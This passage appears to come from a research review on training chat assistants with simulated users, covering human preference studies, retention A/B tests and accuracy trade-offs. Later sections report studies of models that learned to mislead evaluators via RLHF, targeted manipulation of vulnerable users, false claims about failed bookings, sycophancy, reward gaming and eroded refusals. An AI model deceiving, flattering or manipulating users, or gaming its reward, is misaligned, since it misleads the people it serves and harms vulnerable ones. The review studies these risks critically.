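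The trained assistant did significantly better on all four of the study's similarity measures in rounds with three to five answered questions, but had no significant advantage on any of them in rounds with zero or one. This is what we would expect if the trained assistant asks better questions but guesses no better.

The evidence from people is weaker than the evidence from the simulated test without questions. Participants chose when to stop, so the rounds with one answer may differ from the rounds with four in other ways, such as how complete the first request was. The estimates for individual counts are also noisy, and an effect that isn't significant may still exist.

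The study covers one small model and one kind of task, matching a picture, which differs from solving a math problem. It still comes closer than *COLLABLLM* to isolating the value of asking questions. In simulated conversations, the assistant succeeded much more often after training, but it did no better when it had to work from the request alone.

### Programming tasks with checkable results

In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write Python functions from incomplete descriptions. The assistant can question a simulated colleague for up to ten rounds. The colleague can see a reference solution but answers in plain language and doesn't write code. The assistant succeeds only if its function passes ten hidden tests.

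It is hard to tell which of the assistant's messages deserve credit for a success ten rounds later. During training, Zhou and colleagues used a second model, a *critic*, to score each message. The critic is given the reference solution, which the assistant never sees. For example, a question about how the function should treat empty input can earn credit immediately if the critic detects that the solution depends on the answer.

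This method beat other reinforcement learning methods for conversations by 6 percentage points and brought the small Llama model level with GPT-4o on these tasks. This is good evidence that training with simulated conversations can help an assistant succeed in conversations. But the 6 points measure the advantage over other training methods, and don't show how much of the improvement came from better questions rather than better code.

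Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a more revealing comparison in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, because they trained the same model with and without rewards for how it treats the user. The agent, based on the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS, receives a vague report of a software problem and must find the functions that need changing. It can inspect the code and ask a simulated user questions. One part of the reward is based on comparing its list of functions with the correct list. The other parts depend on whether its questions are easy to answer and whether it respects the user's preferences, such as being asked all the questions at the start.

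| Version of Seed-OSS-36B | Correct functions (F1) | Low effort for the user (%) | Follows the user's preferences (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on the task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained on task and user rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

(F1 here penalizes both wrongly listed and missed functions. Unless an agent gets the answer right, it can't count as low effort for the user without asking anything.)

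When trained with the task reward alone, the agent found the right functions much more often but became worse at following preferences. Adding the user rewards greatly improved its manner but barely changed its task score. Training with simulated users can therefore improve either manner or results, depending largely on what the reward measures. The judges in the Berkeley study scored helpfulness without an answer key, which may be one reason correctness barely changed there.

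Sun and colleagues' results also show why success in conversation is a poor measure of how well an agent asks questions. The agent trained on the task reward gained 18 points without becoming any easier on the user, so it may have learned mainly to search code. Interaction clearly helped too, since in another of their comparisons using vague reports, the F1 score was 44.1 without interaction and 64.5 with it. Working out how much of the 18-point gain came from better questions and how much from better searching would require scores on the full reports before and after the same training.

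*UserRL* (2025) extends this kind of training to eight environments. Its trained models also did better with simulated users they had not practiced with, and in some tests with real people. The evidence from real people is thin because only five took part, according to Pranav M R and colleagues. Reinforcement learning worked well only after supervised fine-tuning had taught the models the basics of interacting. Scoring the whole conversation worked better than giving each turn its own reward.

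### The same problems fully stated, before and after

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models on math problems given in pieces. They tested the models on Laban and Hayashi's problems both in pieces and fully stated, a test the other studies lack.

Their method has two stages. First, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to hold off answering, or to ask for specific missing details, until it has everything it needs. In the second stage, the original model answers a problem after getting all the information in one message. The trained copy gets the same information over several messages and learns to match the original's word-by-word probabilities for that answer. No stronger model supplies solutions, so the models have little opportunity to learn new mathematics from a teacher.

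| Model | Fully stated: before → after (%) | In pieces: before → after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.5 → 58.3 | 39.2 → 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 → 83.6 | 58.9 → 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.5 → 73.8 | 44.7 → 71.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.9 → 79.5 | 54.4 → 77.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 88.3 → 89.8 | 61.2 → 82.4 |

On average, the models gained 22 points on problems given in pieces and lost 1 point on problems stated in full. This closely matches the worked example, in which success in conversation rises and problem-solving stays the same. It is the clearest evidence that training can make a model correct more often in conversation without increasing its underlying capability.

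Asking for details explains only part of the improvement, because the simulated user in this test reveals them anyway. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage alone raised the score from 44.7 to 55.6 percent, and the second stage raised it to 71.7. So more than half of the gain came after the model had learned to wait before answering. Some of that later gain came from correcting a habit of waiting too long, and some probably came from better use of details scattered over several messages.

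Training seems to have made the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, less accurate. Its score fell 4 points on the original problems and almost 8 when the pieces were listed in one message. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model of this size has less spare capacity for learning new behavior. The main assistant in the Berkeley study is equally small, so learning better conversational habits might make it somewhat less accurate too.

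The test uses about 100 grade-school problems, so the results can't rule out losses of a few points in the larger models. The simulated user is also cooperative. In a small additional test, the user stated false values and later corrected them, and the trained Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as with the cooperative user. People may also never mention the detail that matters, and then the assistant has to know what to ask.

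Chen and colleagues train their model with supervised fine-tuning and by having it imitate its own answers, whereas most of the other projects use reinforcement learning. The same test would work for those projects and for the assistants that Suh and colleagues have released. It would require a simulated user that none of the assistants had trained with, and a set of problems with known answers, each in a complete version and a version with a detail missing.

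## What people reported and preferred when they used these assistants

Two research teams had paid participants write short texts with assistants trained with simulated users. In both studies people preferred the trained assistant or rated it higher, but neither study included mathematics or programming.

### Choosing between two replies

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each person to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. People chose a topic from a list, such as learning a new language as an adult, and answered a few questions about their plans. They then exchanged at least five messages with two anonymous assistants, whose replies appeared side by side in random order. After each pair of replies, they picked the better one, explained why in at least 12 words, and continued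 the conversation from that reply.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant (%) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with SFTuser against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with SFTuser against trained with RPuser1 | 57.3 | 53.4 to 61.1 |
| Trained with RPuser1 against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5 to 54.9 |

Each comparison includes at least 90 people and 450 choices. A win rate of 58.1 percent is about 2.9 wins and 2.1 losses in a five-message conversation, so the advantage is real but modest. On WildBench, the same assistant beat the untrained one 68.4 percent of the time. The gap between the two win rates may be due to the different tasks, but people may also care less than LLM judges do about whether a reply covers every item on a checklist. Practice with the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference in the study.

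People took a median of 128 seconds to choose between two replies, so most probably read both. They often described the SFTuser-trained assistant as personal, natural and aware of the context. They praised the RPuser1-trained assistant for complete drafts and clean structure, but often found its replies stiff and full of bullet points. The untrained assistant was concise, though it sometimes lost track of earlier details.

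People differed on how long they wanted replies to be. Some found the SFTuser-trained assistant's replies too long. One person chose the untrained assistant because its replies were "straight to the point", while another chose the RPuser1-trained one because its letter was slightly longer. So length may have contributed to the preference for the SFTuser-trained assistant, but it doesn't fully explain it.

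The design probably makes the assistants look more alike than they are. Once a person picked a reply, both assistants continued from it, so the assistant that lost could build on the other's draft. Even so, the SFTuser-trained assistant's win rate tended to rise as conversations went on. The design is also a poor test of clarifying questions, because people may have to choose between a question and a finished draft, and if they pick the question and answer it, both assistants can use the answer.

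The researchers left the RPuser2-trained assistant, which had practiced with real opening messages, out of the user study. RPuser1 writes its own opening messages, so we can't tell from the 57.3 percent win rate how much the realistic follow-ups mattered. The researchers also left out the assistant trained with the same judges but no simulated user, which had matched the SFTuser-trained one on WildBench. If people had liked it as much as the SFTuser-trained assistant, the judges would account for most of the improvement.

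Suh and colleagues chose writing tasks partly because most people can write, while far fewer can program in Python. That choice is reasonable, but it means the study can't show that problem-solving stayed the same. A blog post about learning a language has no correct answer to check against, and nobody ran a program or checked a calculation. The study supports the claim that training improved how the assistant engages with people, but the claim that its ability with numbers and code didn't change depends on the WildBench checklist.

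### Ratings and time spent

The Berkeley team modeled its study on an earlier one by Wu and colleagues, who recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online work. The earlier study used the same three types of writing task, but each person worked with only one assistant, for at least eight exchanges. The assistant was Llama-3.1-8B without extra training, the same model told to ask questions, or CollabLLM, the version trained by looking ahead in simulated conversations. People rated the assistant from 1 to 10 every three exchanges, and rated the document and the whole interaction at the end.

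| Share of participants (%) | Untrained | CollabLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated the document good or better | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rated the document very good | 39.3 | 56.9 |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6 | 63.8 |

The paper's headline result is that satisfaction rose by 17.6 percent. This is exactly the difference between 56.9 and 39.3, so it probably means that the share of people who rated their document very good rose by 17.6 percentage points, not that the average rating rose by 17.6 percent.

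The percentages in the table are consistent with groups of 61 people for the untrained assistant and 58 for CollabLLM. With groups that small, the 95 percent margin of error for a difference between them is about 18 points. The 21-point difference in the share of people who found the assistant highly engaging is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 17.6-point difference in document ratings is borderline.

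People using CollabLLM also finished 10.4 percent sooner than those using the untrained model, a difference of about three minutes given the study's average session of 28 minutes. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while CollabLLM's kept rising.

The assistant that was only instructed to ask questions is an important comparison, because instructions require far fewer resources than training. Its ratings also rose over the conversation, but stayed below CollabLLM's. CollabLLM's users finished 15.6 percent sooner than the instructed assistant's users, which implies that the instructed assistant took about 6 percent longer than the untrained one. It was also instructed to be concise and avoid repetition, yet one person complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Training seems to have helped the model ask questions without wasting as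 much of people's time.

CollabLLM had some of the same faults. One person said that it asked for details they had already given, and that it had too little information about a recent sporting event. Another liked that it made them "think of things you never thought of". A user of the untrained model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

The study's instructions and rating scale may have favored assistants that ask questions. Wu and colleagues told people to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. The rating scale listed useful follow-up questions as one mark of a good assistant. Someone writing for their own purposes might paste in everything they have and find the questions annoying.

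As with the math and coding results, some of the improvement in the documents may come from imitating GPT-4o. A version of Llama trained on GPT-4o's replies without the look-ahead reward would have helped show how much.

### What each measure captures

A rating gives some idea of how good the assistant seemed, but it depends heavily on who gives it. How strict a grader is doesn't matter much when the same person compares two replies, but their choice shows only which reply they preferred, and both may be bad.

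In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine models, about half on mathematics tutoring and half on writing documents. In 186 cases, two people used the same model to write about the same topic. Their ratings of the interaction differed in 78.5 percent of these cases, and by more than one point in 41.9 percent. With this much disagreement, a study that gives each person only one assistant needs many people to detect a small improvement.

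Time spent is hard to interpret on its own, since someone may finish early because the assistant helped or because they gave up. The first explanation is more plausible in Wu and colleagues' study, because people had to complete eight exchanges and rated CollabLLM's documents at least as highly as the others.

In that study, people liked CollabLLM more and spent less time with it. A company that measured engagement in minutes would record a decline, even though its customers got documents they liked and saved three minutes. Measures of effort can also conflict. In the image-description study, people finished sooner but read and wrote more.

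Wu and colleagues write that people found CollabLLM "highly engaging", by which they seem to mean that people rated the interaction highly. Their scale for the periodic ratings reserves its top scores for an assistant that consistently understands the person and gives insightful help. These ratings reflect how the assistant engages with people. They are little evidence of whether anyone would use it again, and neither study measured return visits.

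### Can simulated ratings replace human ones?

Human studies are expensive, so developers often use a simulated user and an LLM judge instead. Dou and colleagues tested whether this gives similar results, using GPT-4o for both roles. They divided the conversations into 27 groups, each combining one of nine models with one of three difficulty levels or document types, and compared the groups' average ratings from people with those from the simulation.

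When the simulator had only basic instructions, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings put the groups in the same order. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also had a profile of a real user, including how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. A simulated conversation of this kind cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

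When GPT-4o rated the real conversations instead, the correlations were 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. So its ratings matched people's fairly well, and more of the disagreement on the writing task came from the simulated user.

The basic simulator's correlation of 0.55 for writing is less impressive than it looks. People rated all the models similarly except for two small ones from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, which account for six of the 27 groups. If people ranked those six groups last, a simulator that also ranked them last but ordered the other 21 at random would average a correlation of about 0.52, which is only slightly lower. Dou and colleagues also extracted the profiles from people's conversations with the assistants being tested, so a profile may contain hints about how the conversation went. This may make the simulator look more accurate than it would be with a new assistant.

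The researchers then used their best simulators to rate 18 models. In the writing task, 17 of the 18 received average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10. Simulated ratings may be good enough to identify a very weak assistant but not to compare two decent ones, which is what a developer usually needs after a round of training. The Berkeley results are another reason for caution, since the RPuser1-trained assistant made large gains with simulated users but didn't win people over.

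### Whether people come back

Companies run A/B tests to find out whether people return, randomly giving some users a new version and others the old one. Four reports describe such tests with chatbots that developers had changed to please users or bring them back. None of the projects used simulated users, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on simulated conversations.

The oldest study is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). It used Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and a second model chose one. The researchers trained three versions of this second model on real users' behavior and compared each with a chatbot that did not select among replies.

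| What the second model predicted | Conversation length (%) | Retention on day 30 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6 | +12.1 |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6 | +24.7 |
| Both | +16.8 | +30.3 |

(Retention is the share of new users who chat on a given day after their first conversation. All changes are relative to no selection.)

Avoiding replies that people would reject barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as choosing replies that kept people talking. Conversation length is therefore a poor measure of whether people return. It also depends on things unrelated to what the chatbot writes, such as a one-second delay, which shortened conversations by 3 percent.

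In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained the company's assistant partly on a prediction of whether people would react to a reply with a heart emoji. The most heavily trained version received 28 percent more hearts, up from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand replies, but its helpfulness score, from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, fell by 16 percent. The two trained versions also ended replies with about half as many follow-up questions and used "bye" more often, probably because people tend to leave a heart when a conversation is ending.

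Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But happy users may both give more hearts and return more often, so training an assistant to collect hearts may not bring anyone back. An assistant that says goodbye too early might even drive people away. The live test measured hearts but not retention, so it doesn't show whether the training affected how many people returned.

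CollabLLM, by contrast, earned higher ratings while asking more questions. The two results may be compatible, because the questions that became rarer at Meta included generic ones such as "How can I help you further?" People may welcome questions about their document and still be glad to get fewer generic ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort at Meta to get people to use its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long tests, seven of eight new versions increased both how often people used the chatbots and how much their users engaged with them. The largest gains were 8.8 percent and 19.4 percent, respectively. The team trained the model on annotators' preferences and real users' conversations. It used single-turn reinforcement learning, which avoided simulating whole conversations.

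Meta scored the version that failed using a model trained to predict people's preferences. The model rated that version's replies above its predecessor's on 70.7 percent of prompts from the public, an unusually high rate, but on only 43.7 percent of prompts from internal testing. In the live test, the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to produce replies that scored well instead of replies that satisfied users, a risk that also applies to training with LLM judges.

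Their report also compares the first version they released to the public with Meta's standard Llama 3 70B model on mathematics and coding. Scores fell from 68.0 percent for Meta's model to 50.5 for theirs on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 86.0 to 66.6 on MBPP, a test of short Python programs. On the easier word problems of GSM8K, they fell only from 95.1 to 92.3. These losses are much larger than those from reinforcement learning with simulated users, and they show that a model can lose capability when developers train it to be more engaging.

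The team used supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused the decline. Supervised fine-tuning is one possible cause, since it led to the largest mathematics loss in the tutoring study by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. The chatbot may also have learned to skip the written steps that hard problems need, because its replies averaged only about 50 to 65 tokens.

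Developers can increase retention without training the model. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to analyze real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and rewrite its instructions. In each of eight rounds, they kept the version with the highest next-day retention if it beat the current version and passed their safety checks. The measured gains add up to 29.4 percent, but choosing the best result from noisy tests usually overstates the improvement. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated a gain of 13.2 percent. For example, if 30 in 100 people returned the next day before the changes, about 34 would return afterwards.

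Zhu and colleagues used retention as a substitute for symptom improvement because their app records return visits automatically. Ideally they would have measured symptoms, but questionnaires are a burden and many people stop filling them in. They cite evidence that people who used Ash more also improved more, which makes retention a reasonable substitute but doesn't show that the extra visits caused the improvement. People may also stop returning because they feel better and no longer need the chatbot.

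Changes to a chatbot's replies or instructions affected retention, so training with simulated users plausibly could too, but these results don't show whether it would raise or lower retention. People might return more often to an assistant that asks better questions because it is useful, or less often because it finishes their work in fewer visits. Finding out would take a much larger study than the two with paid writers. If 20 percent of users normally return, a study would need about 26,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 21 percent.

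## When people prefer answers that are no more accurate

Suppose an assistant gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, both before and after training. How much harm the mistakes do depends partly on how many of them people catch:

errors accepted = wrong answers × share of wrong answers that people accept

Improving an assistant's manner without changing its accuracy can do harm or good. If the assistant gives 20 wrong answers and people accept half of them, they are left with 10 errors. If training makes the answers more convincing and people accept 70 percent of the wrong ones, they are left with 14. But if training makes the answers clearer, so that mistakes are easier to see, and people accept only 30 percent, they are left with 6.

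### Whether clear answers hide errors or expose them

Many experiments on this question compare an AI's answer alone with the same answer plus an explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answer was right for four problems and wrong for the other four. Few participants could solve the problems themselves, so most had to judge whether the AI was right from what they were shown.

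| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct judgments (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.9 | 53 | 53.8 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75.0 | 58 | 58.3 |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76.0 | 55 | 60.4 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 47 | 60.4 |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, because half of the answers were right.)

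Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is a little harsh, since the argument raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. But with 25 people in each condition, the margin of error for a difference between conditions is about 10 points in the last column and 14 in the other two, so we can't conclude much from the table.

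Other experiments have had conflicting results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, without making their decisions more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5 to 89.2 percent and correction of its wrong answers from 27.5 to 47.5 percent. Explanations may have helped there because a question about the logic of an argument usually contains everything needed to check them.

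The LSAT participants also gave the best ratings to these explanations, which had helped them. But people don't always prefer what helps them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which measures that made people think harder reduced their overreliance on AI, although people rated those measures less favorably.

Training can also make answers easier or harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and Chen at OpenAI trained models to write solutions to grade-school math problems while a smaller model tried to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that the smaller model accepted, and a "sneaky" model for incorrect solutions that fooled it. As training went on, people working under time limits judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's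 less accurately.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

Ordinary training might produce a deceptive assistant by accident. The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a *reward model* to predict people's ratings, then training the language model to produce what the reward model scores highly.

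One of their tasks was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The other task was to write a program. They gave a reward for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate the simple checks that people tend to run.

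The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students in computing or electronics had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgments (%) | Wrong outputs accepted (%) |
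| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote.

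This evidence now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

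The critics reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again, the new model learned very little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment. There, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to check.

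Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that popular training software often shortens texts, and that real people can't check a long article in a few minutes either. The second point has some merit. But a model that can't see the passage has little chance of learning to answer correctly, so the flat accuracy on the reading task is weak evidence about ordinary training. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when whoever assigns the reward can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

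### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier helped lead an experiment that trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The conversations included therapy-like talks, help with bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

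In the therapy-like conversations, simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave better ratings to a chatbot that supported the idea. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged them to do it. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. The trained chatbot often claimed the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

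The researchers then changed the therapy-like conversations so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot received a short description of each user, and the descriptions of these few hinted that they were gullible or dependent on it. It learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such a small group is enough because the chatbot loses no reward from the other 98 percent, as long as it can tell the two groups apart. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

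Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behavior. Scores on a toxicity test and two tests of sycophancy (how readily a model tells people what they want to hear) often did not change, even when every simulated user rewarded harm. When only 2 percent of them did, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original's. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the behavior.

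LLM judges did better when they read conversations like those in training. They recognized open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler steering in the booking and advice conversations. The researchers also used a judge to remove bad conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead.

Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward harm, so we can't infer from the experiment how often real or simulated users would do so. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. Still, the risk applies to any project in which the simulated user supplies the reward, such as RLVER.

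A milder case involving real users occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users, and does not mention simulated users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

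Before the release, the update had generally done well on OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding, chat and other qualities, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Preference studies have the same weakness, because people may prefer an assistant for being more helpful or for being more agreeable, and the two studies with paid writers can't fully separate these reasons.

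### Warmth and factual errors

An assistant can also become less accurate even when its training doesn't reward agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations with supervised fine-tuning, using no simulated users or reinforcement learning.

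The models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. After the warmth training, their error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London.

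On GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (many subjects), the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these two tests on the other four models would have concluded that their capability was unchanged. That might be true in one sense, because a model that can name the capital of France may still agree with a sad user who gets it wrong, but the user still receives a wrong answer. The warm models also made more errors on plain questions with no emotion or suggested answer, so a tendency to agree with users can't be the whole explanation.

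Researchers dispute whether warmth was the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and the models' error rates stayed about the same or fell. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, once with ChatGPT's original replies and once with warm versions.

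| Test | Original replies: average change (points) | Warm replies: average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −7 | −6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −7 | −7 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5 | −5 |

Training on the original replies hurt test performance as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the multi-turn training conversations and the tests, which are mostly single questions. The two studies may be compatible, since cold, concise replies could suit factual questions better than ChatGPT's ordinary replies do.

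Warm replies may do some harm, though. When Shi and colleagues used a smaller training set that resembled the tests, warm replies did little harm on most of them. But scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models. All three scored higher on MASK when the tone of the replies varied with the type of question than when the replies were warm.

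Newer models can be warm with less sycophancy, at least with the right instructions. *FIGS* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for warmth in proportion to the situation and tells the model to hold its position under pressure. It cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27.4 to 8.2 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 24.9 percent, and in nearly every case the models still acknowledged what users had disclosed. A strictly factual prompt lowered sycophancy further, but the models then failed to give suitable acknowledgment in 8 to 42 percent of cases.

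Whatever the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues' models got worse at factual and medical questions while their mathematics score stayed about the same. The Berkeley assistants would therefore need their own tests on factual and medical questions, including some in which the user is upset or mistaken.

### Friendly feedback that weakened refusals

Pleasant simulated users can also have unintended effects. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. After each answer, Qwen3-8B, playing a user, gave positive feedback. An "engaged" user wrote, "I appreciate the clear and firm response", and a "practical" one praised the model's stand against misinformation. The simulated users were instructed to accept refusals and not to ask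 for anything more.

Training used this feedback for *self-distillation*, not as a reward. The model calculates how likely each word of its answer would be if it could see the user's comment, and training then moves it toward those probabilities when the comment is absent. The updated model calculates the probabilities for the next round, so small shifts can build up.

On SORRY-Bench, a test with 440 unsafe requests, the original model complied with 31 percent. After training with praise, it complied with up to 55 percent. In a second version of the training, the simulated user instead stated a harmless preference before the answer, such as for clear explanations, and compliance reached 64 percent. The trained models' figures come from the point in training when unsafe behavior was highest on separate validation questions, so they are close to the worst case.

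Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra text slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where a refusal usually begins, and that repetition amplifies the change. In a related experiment, they replaced the simulated user with the single word "Excellent", and compliance rose from 31 to 97 percent. It did not rise when the original model supplied the probabilities in every round, which supports their explanation. The simulated users may have worsened the problem, because they were instructed to praise any answer, including an unsafe one.

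The models trained with fixed phrases did as well as before on GSM8K and on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. The researchers did not report results on these tests for the models trained with simulated users. This is another case in which the usual capability scores did not reveal the problem, but it has limited bearing on ordinary assistant training, because training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect, although training on specially selected ones did.

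### How much depends on the reward

Except in the warmth and self-distillation experiments, the harms in these studies came from what the training rewarded. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Williams and colleagues' chatbot encouraged harm only when talking to the kind of users who had rewarded it for doing so.

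The Berkeley reward is safer than thumbs-up ratings because it did not come from the simulated user. But where the judges couldn't check an answer, a convincing mistake may have scored as well as a correct answer. The gain in specific detail gives careful readers more to check, but invented details can make a wrong answer look well researched.

Suh and colleagues did not test their assistants for sycophancy, manipulation or unsafe compliance, and they did not measure whether people accepted more of the assistants' mistakes. Researchers could measure that fairly easily by picking questions that both the original and the trained assistant get wrong, showing each person one of the two answers, and asking whether it is right. If people accept half of the original assistant's wrong answers, about 390 independent judgments of each assistant would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to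 60 percent for the trained one.

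## Why manner might change while problem-solving does not

Four explanations could account for the split between manner and problem-solving. If the judges in the Berkeley study could not tell a convincing mistake from a correct answer, the training would have done little to improve the assistant's arithmetic. The judges may also have caused most of the improvement, with the simulated user adding little. Fine-tuning may mostly bring out abilities a model already has, or reinforcement learning may change a model too little to affect its existing skills. These explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably true.

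### What the reward could detect

Suh and colleagues asked their judges to consider whether a reply was useful, clear and suited to the user's intent. Accuracy comes up only in the score descriptions. For example, a reply with "notable inaccuracies, omissions, or clarity issues" gets 4 or 5 out of 10, and a 10 requires accurate information. The judges had no answer key and could not run code. They wrote only a brief explanation with each score, which left little room to redo a long calculation.

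To get a reply's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose a user asks what a $640 laptop costs after a 15 percent discount and 8 percent sales tax. The right answer is $587.52. An assistant that subtracts 7 percent gets $595.20. The judge rewards clear replies but doesn't check the arithmetic.

| Reply | Answer | Score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
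| Clear | $587.52 (right) | 8 | +1.12 |
| Clear | $595.20 (wrong) | 8 | +1.12 |
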